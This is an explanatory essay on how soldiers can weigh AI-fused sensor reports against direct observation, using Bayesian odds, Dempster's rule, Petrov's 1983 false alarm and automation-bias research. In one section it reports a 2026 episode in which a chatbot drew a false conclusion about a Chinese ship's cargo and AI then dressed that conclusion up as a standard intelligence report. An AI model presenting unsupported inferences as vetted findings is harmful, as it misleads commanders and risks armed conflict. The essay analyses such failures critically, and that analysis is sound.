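"Nothing detected" means only that the sensors detected nothing at the farmhouse. To conclude that nothing is there, a user has to know where the sensors looked and how often they would detect a person who was present.

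Suppose fighters occupy 30 of 100 farmhouses, and a short drone flight detects the occupants of an occupied house one time in five. The drone finds people in 6 houses and reports nothing at the other 94, of which 24 are occupied. Each of those 94 houses therefore has about a 26% chance of being occupied, compared with 30% before the flight. A search that detects occupants nine times in ten would leave 3 occupied houses among 73, or about 4%, but the screen may show the same green outline after either search.

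Robotics engineers deal with this by giving a map three states. In an occupancy grid, a common type of robot map, each small square is marked occupied, free or unknown, and it is marked free only after a sensor has measured through it. The software at the farm has only two states, hostile and clear, so it marks the unseen rooms as clear, along with any place where a shape scored below the classifier's threshold or a sighting was lost to a failed radio.

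Soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait received an all-clear of this kind on 1 March 2026. They had been in bunkers since seven in the morning. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced "all clear", and they took off their helmets and protective gear. About twenty minutes later an Iranian drone came through the roof of the command post and killed six of them. The Army's investigation found that radar and other defences did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded, according to the Associated Press account in The Straits Times, *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that American and allied forces intercepted most of that day's attacks.

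Neither article mentions AI, and the error can occur without it. The announcement could mean at most that the defenders knew of no further threat, but the soldiers had to act as if none existed. They could not tell how many drones of that type the radar would miss.

### Enemy deception

An enemy who knows what the sensors look for can fake it or hide it. Armies have long used dummy vehicles, false radio traffic, camouflage and planted rumours, all of which can mislead an AI system as they can a human analyst. For example, a classifier can work as trained and still label a good mock-up "rocket launcher".

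Deception weakens the usual reason for believing several sensors that agree. A camera and a radio receiver rarely fail by accident at the same place and time, so their agreement is normally strong evidence, but an enemy can prepare false evidence for both. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies set up dummy landing craft, transmitted the radio traffic of an army group that did not exist and sent matching stories through double agents. German intelligence could compare three kinds of source and find that they agreed, but the Allies controlled all three, so treating them as independent was in effect counting one source three times.

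A decoy launcher can still be identified by what the deceiver did not copy. A real launcher needs a crew, fuel and ammunition, leaves marks in soft ground, and moves from time to time. A patrol nearby may see at once that the decoy is canvas and timber, while a drone overhead may need hours of footage to show that nobody goes near it.

### Invented text and the Chinese ship

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the text so far. It often summarises documents correctly when they are included in its input. But unless developers add a separate check, nothing compares its sentences with the documents, and its false sentences are as fluent as its true ones. At the farm, the model might receive the entries "truck departed 06:10" and "status clear". It could take "clear" in its infantry sense and write that troops searched the farmhouse and found it empty. The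 sergeant would have good reason to believe that sentence, and the only sign of the error would be the absence of a search report.

In spring 2026 a chatbot's error nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN reported the episode on 18 September, citing four anonymous people familiar with it, and *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

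The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Commanders treated the report as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and, according to two of CNN's sources, armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials then examined the underlying intelligence more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

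The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Readers learn to trust a report in the standard format because an analyst has normally weighed its sources. Here the software produced the format without an analyst doing that work. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the document as formatted like any other. An officer who saw only the report therefore had no visible reason to doubt it. The error was still visible in the underlying intelligence about the manifest, but someone had to go back and read it.

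CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The accounts don't establish whether the chatbot made up an item or drew a bad inference from a real one. Vacuum pumps on a manifest, for example, could be for a uranium enrichment plant or a food factory. A made-up item is easy to catch because it is missing from the manifest, but a bad inference is harder to catch because the reader has to know what else a listed item could be for. Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive explains what prompted the officials to look again, so it is unclear whether a required check worked or one person happened to be suspicious.

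No official has confirmed the story in these accounts. Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, reports that Central Command did not immediately answer a request for comment. That article, Schuler, The Maritime Executive, Ynet and Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* all rely on CNN's four sources for the episode, and some of the four may have heard about it from one another.

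The sources told CNN that comparable errors had happened before, but the articles give no number. The articles report that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools under different safety rules, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. One command may therefore check an intelligence report carefully while another sends one out unchecked, and the two reports can look identical to the soldier who receives them.

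## How much weight a report and an observation each deserve

The sergeant at the fictional farmhouse has a report that the house is clear and a sighting of an armed figure upstairs. How much weight each deserves depends on how often such a report or sighting occurs when an enemy is in the house and how often it occurs when none is. Bayes' rule uses those frequencies to calculate the chance that an enemy is there, but it works only if the report and the sighting bear on the same question.

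### Real and apparent conflict

Two statements conflict only if they cannot both be true. "Farm clear as of 06:10" and "armed man, upstairs window, 06:50" can both be true, because someone may have walked in during the forty minutes between them. The statements may also refer to different places, if the green outline belongs to the farm next door or the sergeant is looking at the wrong house.

Sometimes a report and an observation seem to conflict only because their terms are defined differently. "Clear" on the sergeant's screen means only that the system has no record of an enemy in the house, so there could still be a man at the window. An armed man is also not necessarily hostile. If he is a farmer with a shotgun, the sergeant has seen an armed man even though there is no enemy in the house.

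Even with the mismatch explained, the sergeant still has to know whether an enemy is in the house now to judge whether the patrol can safely cross the yard. A correct report about 06:10 is still evidence, since most houses that were empty at 06:10 are empty at 06:50, but it is weaker evidence than a report from a minute ago. The calculations below therefore treat the report and the sighting as evidence for or against one claim, that at least one enemy fighter is in this farmhouse now. The house is "occupied" if that claim is true and "empty" if it is false, even if the farmer is at home.

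### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance is therefore odds of 20 to 80, or 1/4. Bayes' rule then needs one multiplication for each piece of evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a test, it is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate (*Bayes' Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003). Evidence with a ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

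Strong evidence can still leave a claim improbable. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) describes a test that is positive in 99% of cases where a hypothesis is true and 2% of cases where it is false. A positive result multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by about 50. Before the test, though, the hypothesis has only a 0.5% chance of being true, so a positive result raises the odds to about 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

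A classifier's score has the same weakness, because it depends on how common the object was in the training pictures. Elkan (2001) derives the correction in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Suppose half of the training pictures showed a pickup truck, and labels with a score of 0.91 were right 91% of the time. The odds at that score are 91 to 9, or about 10 to 1. If one picture in 100 from the district around the farm shows a pickup, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of even. The same score then raises them to about 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. This assumes that pickups and everything else look the same in the district as in training.

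### The farmhouse in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose enemy fighters occupy 20% of farmhouses like this one, which gives starting odds of 1/4. The system reports "clear" for 10% of the occupied houses and 90% of the empty ones, so the likelihood ratio of a "clear" is 10/90, or 1/9. Soldiers who look at the windows think they see an armed figure at 60% of the occupied houses and 5% of the empty ones, so the likelihood ratio of a sighting is 60/5, or 12. After both a "clear" and a sighting, the odds that the house is occupied are 1/4 × 1/9 × 12 = 1/3, a probability of 25%.

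Counting houses gives the same answer. Of 1,000 farmhouses, 200 have an enemy inside and 800 are empty. The system marks 20 of the occupied houses and 720 of the empty ones as clear. Soldiers see a figure at 12 of those 20 and mistakenly think they see one at 36 of those 720. So soldiers report a figure at 48 houses that the system marked clear, and 12 of those houses are occupied.

The report alone would lower the sergeant's starting estimate of 20% to about 3%, and the sighting alone would raise it to 75%. Together they nearly cancel, because the report divides the odds by 9 and the sighting multiplies them by 12, a combined factor of 4/3 that brings the estimate to 25%. A company commander who knows that fighters rarely use this valley might start from 5%, and the same evidence would raise that to only about 7%. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people can disagree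 about how probable a claim was beforehand and still agree on how strongly it predicts the evidence. The sergeant and the commander could both accept the factor of 4/3 and see that they differ only about how likely fighters were to be in the valley beforehand.

Now suppose the report is old, and fighters have entered half of the currently occupied houses since the last look. The system shows 90% of that half as clear, because those houses were empty at the time, and 10% of the other half, which were already occupied. Overall, it shows "clear" for 50% of the houses that are occupied now. The likelihood ratio of the report rises from 1/9 to 5/9, the odds become 1/4 × 5/9 × 12 = 5/3, and the chance of an enemy is 62.5%. The sergeant needs to know the time of the last look to tell which of the two figures applies.

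An observation can lose weight in the same way. From 400 metres in poor light, soldiers might report seeing a figure at 30% of the occupied houses and 10% of the empty ones. The sighting's likelihood ratio is then 3 instead of 12, and with a fresh "clear" the chance of an enemy is about 8%.

### A rule for two sources that disagree

Soldiers seldom know the separate error rates for occupied and empty houses. At best they know roughly how often the system is right and how often they are. A simpler formula uses only these two accuracies. It assumes that the question is yes-or-no, that both answers are equally likely beforehand, that each source is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is true, and that the two sources' errors are independent.

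Let a be the system's accuracy and h the human's. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The system is right and the human wrong with probability a(1 − h), and the human is right and the system wrong with probability h(1 − a). The chance that the system is right when they disagree is therefore:

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

If a system is right 95% of the time and a soldier is right 80% of the time, the formula gives 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), so the system is right in about 83% of their disagreements. That figure falls to 50% if the soldier is also right 95% of the time, and to 16% if the soldier is right 99% of the time. Most of the system's correct answers are on questions the soldier also gets right, so they don't help show which of the two is right when they disagree.

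A person's accuracy also varies with the question. The same soldier might be right 99% of the time about whether the bridge ahead is standing, but 80% of the time about what type of vehicle is a kilometre away. That soldier should overrule the system about the bridge and defer to it about the vehicle.

The formula assumes that both answers are equally likely, which matters when someone applies it to a particular dispute. Suppose 20% of houses are occupied, and the system and the soldier are each right 95% of the time. When the system reports "clear" and the soldier reports an enemy, the system is right 80% of the time, because most houses are empty. When the system reports an enemy and the soldier sees none, the system is right 20% of the time. The formula gives 50%, the average of the two.

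Independence is harder to meet. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes it as an idealised setting in which neither side sees the other's output before giving its own, and concedes that many real deployments may not satisfy it. For example, a sergeant's observation of a window is not independent if the sergeant has already read "clear" on the screen.

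Campagner and colleagues also cite a mathematical result by Peng and others that a rule using only the two sources' overall accuracies generally cannot beat both sources. For example, a patrol that always follows the more accurate source is right exactly as often as that source. To do better, the patrol has to use information about the particular case, such as the age of the footage. The psychologist Paul Meehl called one type of useful detail a "broken leg". A formula based on a man's habits may be right that he goes to the cinema on Fridays, but someone who knows he broke his leg this morning can correct its prediction for tonight. A figure at the window may be such a detail, one the system did not have when it marked the house clear.

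### The costs of being wrong

The patrol should take cover even if the chance of an enemy in the house is only 25%, because being shot is far worse than taking cover needlessly. Elkan writes that it can be optimal to act as if one possibility is true even when another is more probable. His example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The threshold follows from comparing two expected costs. Let p be the probability of an enemy, C_false the cost of acting when there is none, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when there is one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is therefore better when:

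p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose the harm of taking cover needlessly is 1 and the harm of standing in the open before an armed enemy is 20. The patrol should then take cover if the probability of an enemy is above 1/21, or about 5%. For firing, suppose the harm of shooting into a house with no enemy is 9, since a family may live there, and the harm of holding fire when an enemy is present is 1, since the patrol is already behind a wall. The patrol should then fire only if the probability is above 9/10, or 90%. The probability is 25% with a fresh report and 62.5% with an old one. Both fall between the two thresholds, so the patrol should take cover and hold its fire in either case, and the sergeant can act correctly without deciding whether the system or the soldier is right.

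These harms are matters of judgement, and they change with the situation. A patrol caught in the open yard has more to lose by holding fire than one behind a wall. The law or the patrol's orders can also forbid firing when in doubt, even if the calculation favours it.

Elkan warns that people often measure the costs in such a table from different starting points. Taking cover delays the patrol whether or not there is an enemy, so it should arguably cost 1 in both cases. Here the correction only moves the threshold from 1/21 to 1/20.

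If the system marks every house either "clear" or "hostile", the farmhouse figures give four possible combinations:

| Report and observation | Chance of an enemy | Above the 5% threshold for cover? | Above the 90% threshold for firing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear", nobody seen | 1% | No | No |
| "Clear", figure seen | 25% | Yes | No |
| "Hostile", nobody seen | 49% | Yes | No |
| "Hostile", figure seen | 96% | Yes | Yes |

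With these numbers, a patrol that takes cover if either source indicates an enemy, and considers firing only if both do, makes the same choices as it would using the full calculation. Campagner and colleagues analyse both rules in a medical setting, calling the either-source rule "diagnostic alertness" and the both-sources rule "diagnostic skepticism".

The shortcut can fail when the report is old. Suppose the screen shows "clear" for half of the occupied houses. A house marked "clear" with nobody at the window then has a 5.5% chance of holding an enemy, just above the threshold for cover, so the patrol should stay behind the wall even though neither source indicates an enemy.

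### Unknown error rates

The sergeant does not know that the system marks 10% of occupied farmhouses as clear, and a figure from a desert exercise might not hold for farms in a wet valley. An overall average can also mislead, because a system that is right about 95% of buildings might be right about 99% of open sheds but only 60% of houses with shuttered upper floors. The average is therefore not enough for what researchers call calibrated trust, which is reliance on a source that matches how often it is right in the situation at hand.

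Small samples add more uncertainty. If a unit has checked 20 of the system's reports and found 19 correct, the observed accuracy is 95%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 99.9%. When the system disagrees with a soldier who is right 95% of the time, the disagreement formula then puts the probability that the system is right anywhere from 14% to 98%.

Using ranges shows whether this uncertainty affects the decision. Suppose the system marks between 5% and 50% of occupied houses as clear, and soldiers falsely see a figure at between 2% and 20% of empty ones. With the other farmhouse numbers unchanged, the chance of an enemy lies between 4% and 81%. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but all of it is below the 90% threshold for firing and nearly all of it is above the 5% threshold for cover. The patrol's best action is therefore to take cover without firing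 almost everywhere in the range.

If the range did straddle a threshold, better evidence would be worth some delay. A second sighting with the same likelihood ratio of 12 would raise the chance from 25% to 80%. But it would have to come from another angle or another sensor, because a coat on a hook that fooled the sergeant would probably fool the next soldier who looked from the same spot.

### Sources that share evidence or errors

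Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether an enemy is in the house. Suppose the sergeant's sighting is the only evidence, so the chance of an enemy is 75%, and the farmhouse turns red on the map because the sergeant entered that sighting. A sergeant who treats the red mark as a separate "hostile" report multiplies the odds by another 9 and gets 96%, which is above the threshold for firing, even though the chance is still 75% because the mark only repeats the sighting.

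*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In the model, the benefit of an AI recommendation is the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge, minus the loss from combining the two badly. When the person and a weak AI share a moderate amount of evidence, the loss exceeds the gain, so the person decides better without the recommendation, even though it contains real information. A more capable AI can make up for the loss. But when the person and the AI share most of their evidence, it is always better in the model to leave the decision to one of them alone. If the person combined the evidence correctly, having more of it would never make their decisions worse on average.

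The model builds on laboratory experiments by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann, in which people treated overlapping information as independent. It does not show how often soldiers make this mistake.

Shared errors also make a disagreement stronger evidence for whichever source is usually more accurate. Suppose again that the system is right 95% of the time and the soldier 80%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If fog or a good decoy often fools both, they might both be wrong in 4% of cases. Only the system is then wrong in 1% of cases and only the soldier in 16%, so the system is right in 94% of their disagreements, compared with 83% if their errors are independent. Agreement becomes less reassuring, because both are wrong in about 5% of the cases where they agree, up from about 1%.

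### Zadeh's example

Fusion software can also use Dempster's rule, a well-known alternative to Bayes' rule. In the theory behind it, some of a source's belief can go to "either A or B" when the evidence doesn't show which is true. The rule multiplies the beliefs of two sources, discards every contradictory combination, and scales up the rest to total 100%.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed how this can go wrong, in an example that the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Neutrosophy* repeats. Two doctors examine a patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. The other is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their beliefs in it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 99.99% as contradiction and scales the 0.0001 up to 1, which makes a brain tumour certain.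 If a camera and a radar disagreed in this way about a vehicle, the map could show it with certainty as something that was very unlikely according to both sensors, such as a missile launcher.

The size of the chance each doctor gives the tumour makes no difference. The result would still be 100% if each gave it 40% instead of 1%. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes a generalised version in which the result does not depend on the numbers the sources supply.

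Bayes' rule would produce the same absurd result if the three illnesses were equally likely beforehand, because each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If each doctor instead gave their own diagnosis 98% and the other two illnesses 1% each, Bayes' rule would put the tumour at about 0.5%. The absurdity therefore comes mostly from the zeros, and a system can avoid it by never ruling out a possibility completely. Defenders of Dempster's rule have also changed the example. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival rule, objects that one such defence, by Haenni, solves a modified problem and leaves Zadeh's original unsolved.

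Other rules keep the contradiction visible. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several rules on a version of the example with beliefs of 90% and 10%. Dempster's rule again gives certainty to the minority view. Yager's rule gives it 1% and assigns the remaining 99% to "don't know", while Dubois and Prade's rule gives 81% to "one of the two main candidates". For a patrol, either of the last two results is more useful than a false certainty, because it shows that somebody should look again.

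Engineers can also have the software reject a result when the sources contradict each other too strongly. But *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that no theory determines how much conflict is too much, so engineers choose the limit more or less arbitrarily. Researchers still use Zadeh's case to test new methods, as in *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025). Two reliable sources that describe the same object should almost never contradict each other as strongly as the sources in that case. When two sources do, probably either one is broken or they describe different objects, and averaging or multiplying their outputs cannot fix either problem.

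### Stanislav Petrov's reasoning in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new missile-detection satellites. The system reported an American missile launch, then four more. It rated the alert's reliability as "highest", according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, and protocol required him to rely on the computer readouts. Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he had been right when nothing had exploded twenty-three minutes later.

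His best-known argument was that five missiles were too few for an American attack, which he had learned would be massive. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". This is a judgement about a likelihood ratio. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in 100 American first strikes would begin with five missiles, and that a fault would produce such an alert on one in 1,000 peaceful nights. The alert is then ten times as probable under attack as in peace. If the chance of an attack that night was one in 1,000 beforehand, the alert raises it only to about 1%.

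Petrov also knew that other operators had registered no missiles. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* identifies their equipment as ground-based radar, which would have detected incoming missiles minutes after the satellites did. Early in the alert, the radar would have shown nothing whether or not the launches were real, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence of a false alarm. That evidence grew stronger with each minute that the radar still showed nothing after missiles should have appeared.

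The clarity of the alert also made him suspicious. It had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, which he doubted was possible under the circumstances. Passing every check is evidence of a fault only if false alerts do so more often than real launches. If the checks all used data from the same satellite, their number also didn't show how much independent confirmation he had.

The five alerts probably had a single cause. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, infer that the satellite, the sun and an American missile field in Montana had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. As different clouds caught the light, the system reported more launches. The three describe this explanation as a guess, but if it is right, the second to fifth alerts added almost no evidence to the first.

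Petrov was never certain that the alarm was false, and thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50, according to the BBC. Even at those odds, the consequences of each possible mistake could justify his choice to dismiss it. Confirming a false alarm might have led Soviet leaders to launch their own missiles and start a full nuclear war. If he dismissed a real attack by five missiles, they would have lost minutes of warning, and he believed that five missiles could do only limited damage.

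The same reasoning could have failed on another night. Forden suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack after someone accidentally loaded a realistic training tape. Reasoning from the number of missiles would have supported that alarm, but the officers checked the raw data from their satellites and the separate warning radars, found no sign of an attack in either, and cancelled the alert within minutes. Petrov had no second satellite with a different view of the missile fields. According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently added one the next year so that sunlight could not blind both at once.

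## Following a wrong report against visible evidence

Petrov rejected an alert that his computers rated as highly reliable, and he was right. But pilots, doctors and soldiers have followed wrong alerts or recommendations when contrary evidence was available. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or to rely on the absence of one, despite such evidence.

The idea of automation bias comes from 1990s research on airline cockpits. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues use the term for two kinds of error that people make when they let automated cues replace their own search for information. People either follow a wrong cue (an error of commission) or fail to act because no cue appeared (an error of omission).

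The sergeant at the fictional farmhouse would make an error of commission by following the device's recommended route straight across the yard while an armed man is visible upstairs. If the device makes no sound because it has no hostile track nearby, and the sergeant therefore doesn't take cover, that is an error of omission.

Neither error counts as automation bias unless there was contrary evidence. The soldiers at Port Shuaiba took off their helmets after a false all-clear, but nothing in the accounts suggests they had seen or heard anything to contradict it.

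### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, which they see as negligence, a person follows an automated system's cue without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to get. In the strong form, which they see as misplaced deference, the person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the cue anyway.

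In the weak form, a sergeant sees the green outline on the map and leads the patrol across the yard without looking up at the windows, although one glance would have revealed the armed man. In the strong form, the sergeant looks, sees the man and his rifle, and decides that the system must be right.

Now suppose someone opens fire on the patrol from the wood behind it. The sergeant has two or three seconds, sees a green outline on the nearest building and orders everyone inside. The man upstairs was visible from the yard, but nobody had time to look for him. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call this automation bias. They count evidence as accessible only if someone with the right training could recognise the contradiction without unreasonable difficulty, which excludes evidence that workload or poor design puts out of practical reach. The drone's footage is also out of the sergeant's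 reach, because it is stored on a server at battalion headquarters.

They apply the same test to Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to list potential targets. Analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some of its suggestions before approving them. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify a target, the resulting deaths are due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Telling those analysts to be more sceptical would achieve little if they still had only seconds to check a target.

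The strong form is hard to tell apart from sensible reliance on a better source. In the earlier farmhouse calculation, a sergeant who sees a figure but has a recent report of "clear" is right to conclude that the house is probably empty, but would still be wrong to cross the open yard. If the report is old, a sergeant who draws the same conclusion is trusting it more than its age justifies.

The same difficulty affects an experiment by Rosbach and others that Jovchevski and colleagues use as their main example of the strong form. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples with and without an AI's help. In 67 of the 560 estimates they made with help, the experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's. Switching improved 29 estimates and worsened 38. Those 38, about 7% of the 560, are the cases of automation bias. But the experts could not know which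 switches would be harmful, and anyone who defers to a source that is right in most disputes will sometimes abandon a correct answer. The harmful switches would need to clearly outnumber the helpful ones to show excessive trust, and a margin of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply to the related objection that people may defer because they are reasonably unsure of themselves. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with few applicants who have irregular incomes. The officer's doubts about such an applicant don't justify letting the system decide, because the officer knows the system is weak on these cases. Similarly, a sergeant who knows that the drone could not see into the house has little reason to accept "clear" for the upper floor, however well the system does elsewhere.

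### Saving effort or trusting too much

Psychologists explain automation bias in two ways. The first is that people follow the system's cue to save the effort of opening the footage or studying each window. If this is right, errors should become more common as checking gets harder, and most of them should disappear when someone puts the contrary evidence next to the cue. The second is that people trust the system more than its record warrants. If so, they should keep following it even with the contrary evidence in view, and those who think most highly of the system should make the most errors.

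Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes experiments that mostly support the effort explanation. Seventy students read a scenario in which a flight computer indicates a fire in engine 1, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student chose 18 times which engine to turn off, given different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. The students generally followed whichever source was more reliable and had no overall preference for the computer, although some consistently favored one source. The scenario gave them all the evidence at once, so it tested how they weighed the computer against the gauges, not whether they would have looked at the gauges in flight.

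In another of Skitka's experiments, 80 students followed a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the six events the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 and students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.9 of them.

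The students who made these errors estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so excessive trust is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it took over responsibility for watching the gauges, made more errors of both kinds. The aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

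Experienced pilots can make the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulator test in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the researchers had reminded them before the flight of five other indicators of an engine fire. Afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs.

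Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there. If soldiers do this too, a sergeant's account after a firefight may not settle whether anyone looked at the windows.

Some evidence points to trust instead. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and others in which participants decided whether to cooperate with another player after studying that player's earlier choices. Among participants who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of those without advice cooperated, compared with 44% of those whose advice to cooperate was labelled "AI". The same advice from a supposed expert had no significant effect. These participants had already studied the evidence and reached their own conclusion, so a wish to avoid that work cannot explain why they changed their minds.

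Both explanations may be right in different situations. In Skitka's earlier work, as Jovchevski and colleagues summarise it, believing that computers are superior strongly predicted compliance when all the data were easy to see. Attention and effort mattered more when the data were harder to get. An analyst who has to request old footage is therefore more likely to skip the check. A sergeant looking at the man in the window can go wrong only by deferring to the system or by failing to take in what is there. Researchers find it hard to tell these two errors apart because a record of where someone looked doesn't show what they noticed.

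### The 1992 cockpit simulation

The best-known result on automation bias comes from a flight simulation with airline crews. An engine was damaged, and the automated and traditional instruments gave conflicting indications of which of the two engines was worse. Of the crews using an automated electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of the crews using a paper one.

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) concludes that automating a checklist discourages crews from gathering information. Later papers from the same research group report that crews with the more automated checklists also discussed fewer pieces of information before deciding. This fits the effort explanation, since a crew that talks less about the engine readings has fewer chances to notice that they conflict.

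The percentages probably come from very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what appears to be the same simulation, in which twelve crews from one airline flew a routine trip of four legs. It compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones, one that required the crew to acknowledge each item and one that marked completed items automatically. If four crews used each version, 75% means three crews and 25% means one. If the type of checklist made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 24% of the time.

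Descriptions of the error also vary. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the crews shut down an engine that was not on fire, whereas Aviation Today reports only that they shut down an engine. The simulation is good evidence that professional crews can make this error, but it doesn't reliably show how much more likely automation makes it. Skitka based the seventy students' engine scenario on this simulation, and their average bias disappeared once they had both sets of readings in front of them.

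### Conditions that strengthen the effect

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments of the preceding decades. Their findings and later experiments point to several conditions that make automation bias more likely or more harmful:

- The system recommends a specific action instead of only presenting information. A route drawn across the farmyard should therefore cause more errors than a mark on the house.
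- The user can't see how confident the system is in each case, as when every "clear" building has the same green outline.
- Other tasks compete for attention. People then monitor automation less closely, and experts do so as well as beginners.
- Time is short. In the experiment with pathologists, time pressure didn't make wrong deference more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates much worse.
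- The system has a good reputation or a long record of accuracy, or the organisation discourages people from challenging it.

Giving a soldier only one task doesn't remove the problem. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as reading a scan for signs of cancer. Experience doesn't reliably prevent it either. Wrong AI advice made radiologists at all levels of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow it. Among the airline pilots in the 1998 study, the more experienced made more errors of omission.

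Soldiers rarely work alone, but a second person may not catch what the first one misses. Skitka compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone and found no significant difference in either kind of error. The second student in each pair also had to solve arithmetic problems, much as a platoon's second-in-command also has to answer the radio.

### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

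People who use a more accurate system see fewer errors, but they may catch a smaller share of them, partly because each error takes longer to find. If an analyst needs one minute to compare a report with the footage, finding an error takes about ten minutes of checking when one report in 10 is wrong and nearly 17 hours when one in 1,000 is. An analyst with other duties will reasonably check less often when errors are that rare.

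People are also worse at seeing things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images similar to those from a baggage scanner. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

The errors that remain are also likely to be more convincing. Someone will report a truck that the map shows in the middle of a lake, and the developers will fix the fault, but nobody learns of the mistake when the map marks an occupied house "clear" and no patrol goes there.

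Together these effects can cancel the benefit of a better system. As an invented example, suppose one version marks 100 of 1,000 buildings wrongly, and soldiers who check nearly everything catch 90 of the errors and miss 10. An improved version marks only 20 wrongly, but the soldiers now seldom check, so they catch 8 and miss 12. If they had kept checking as before, they would have missed only 2. Whether an improvement backfires depends on how much checking declines.

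Steady performance may reduce people's scrutiny of a system more than high accuracy does. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, the volunteers noticed about a third of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they noticed about four-fifths. A system that has worked the same way for weeks may therefore get less scrutiny than one that users have recently seen fail.

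### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

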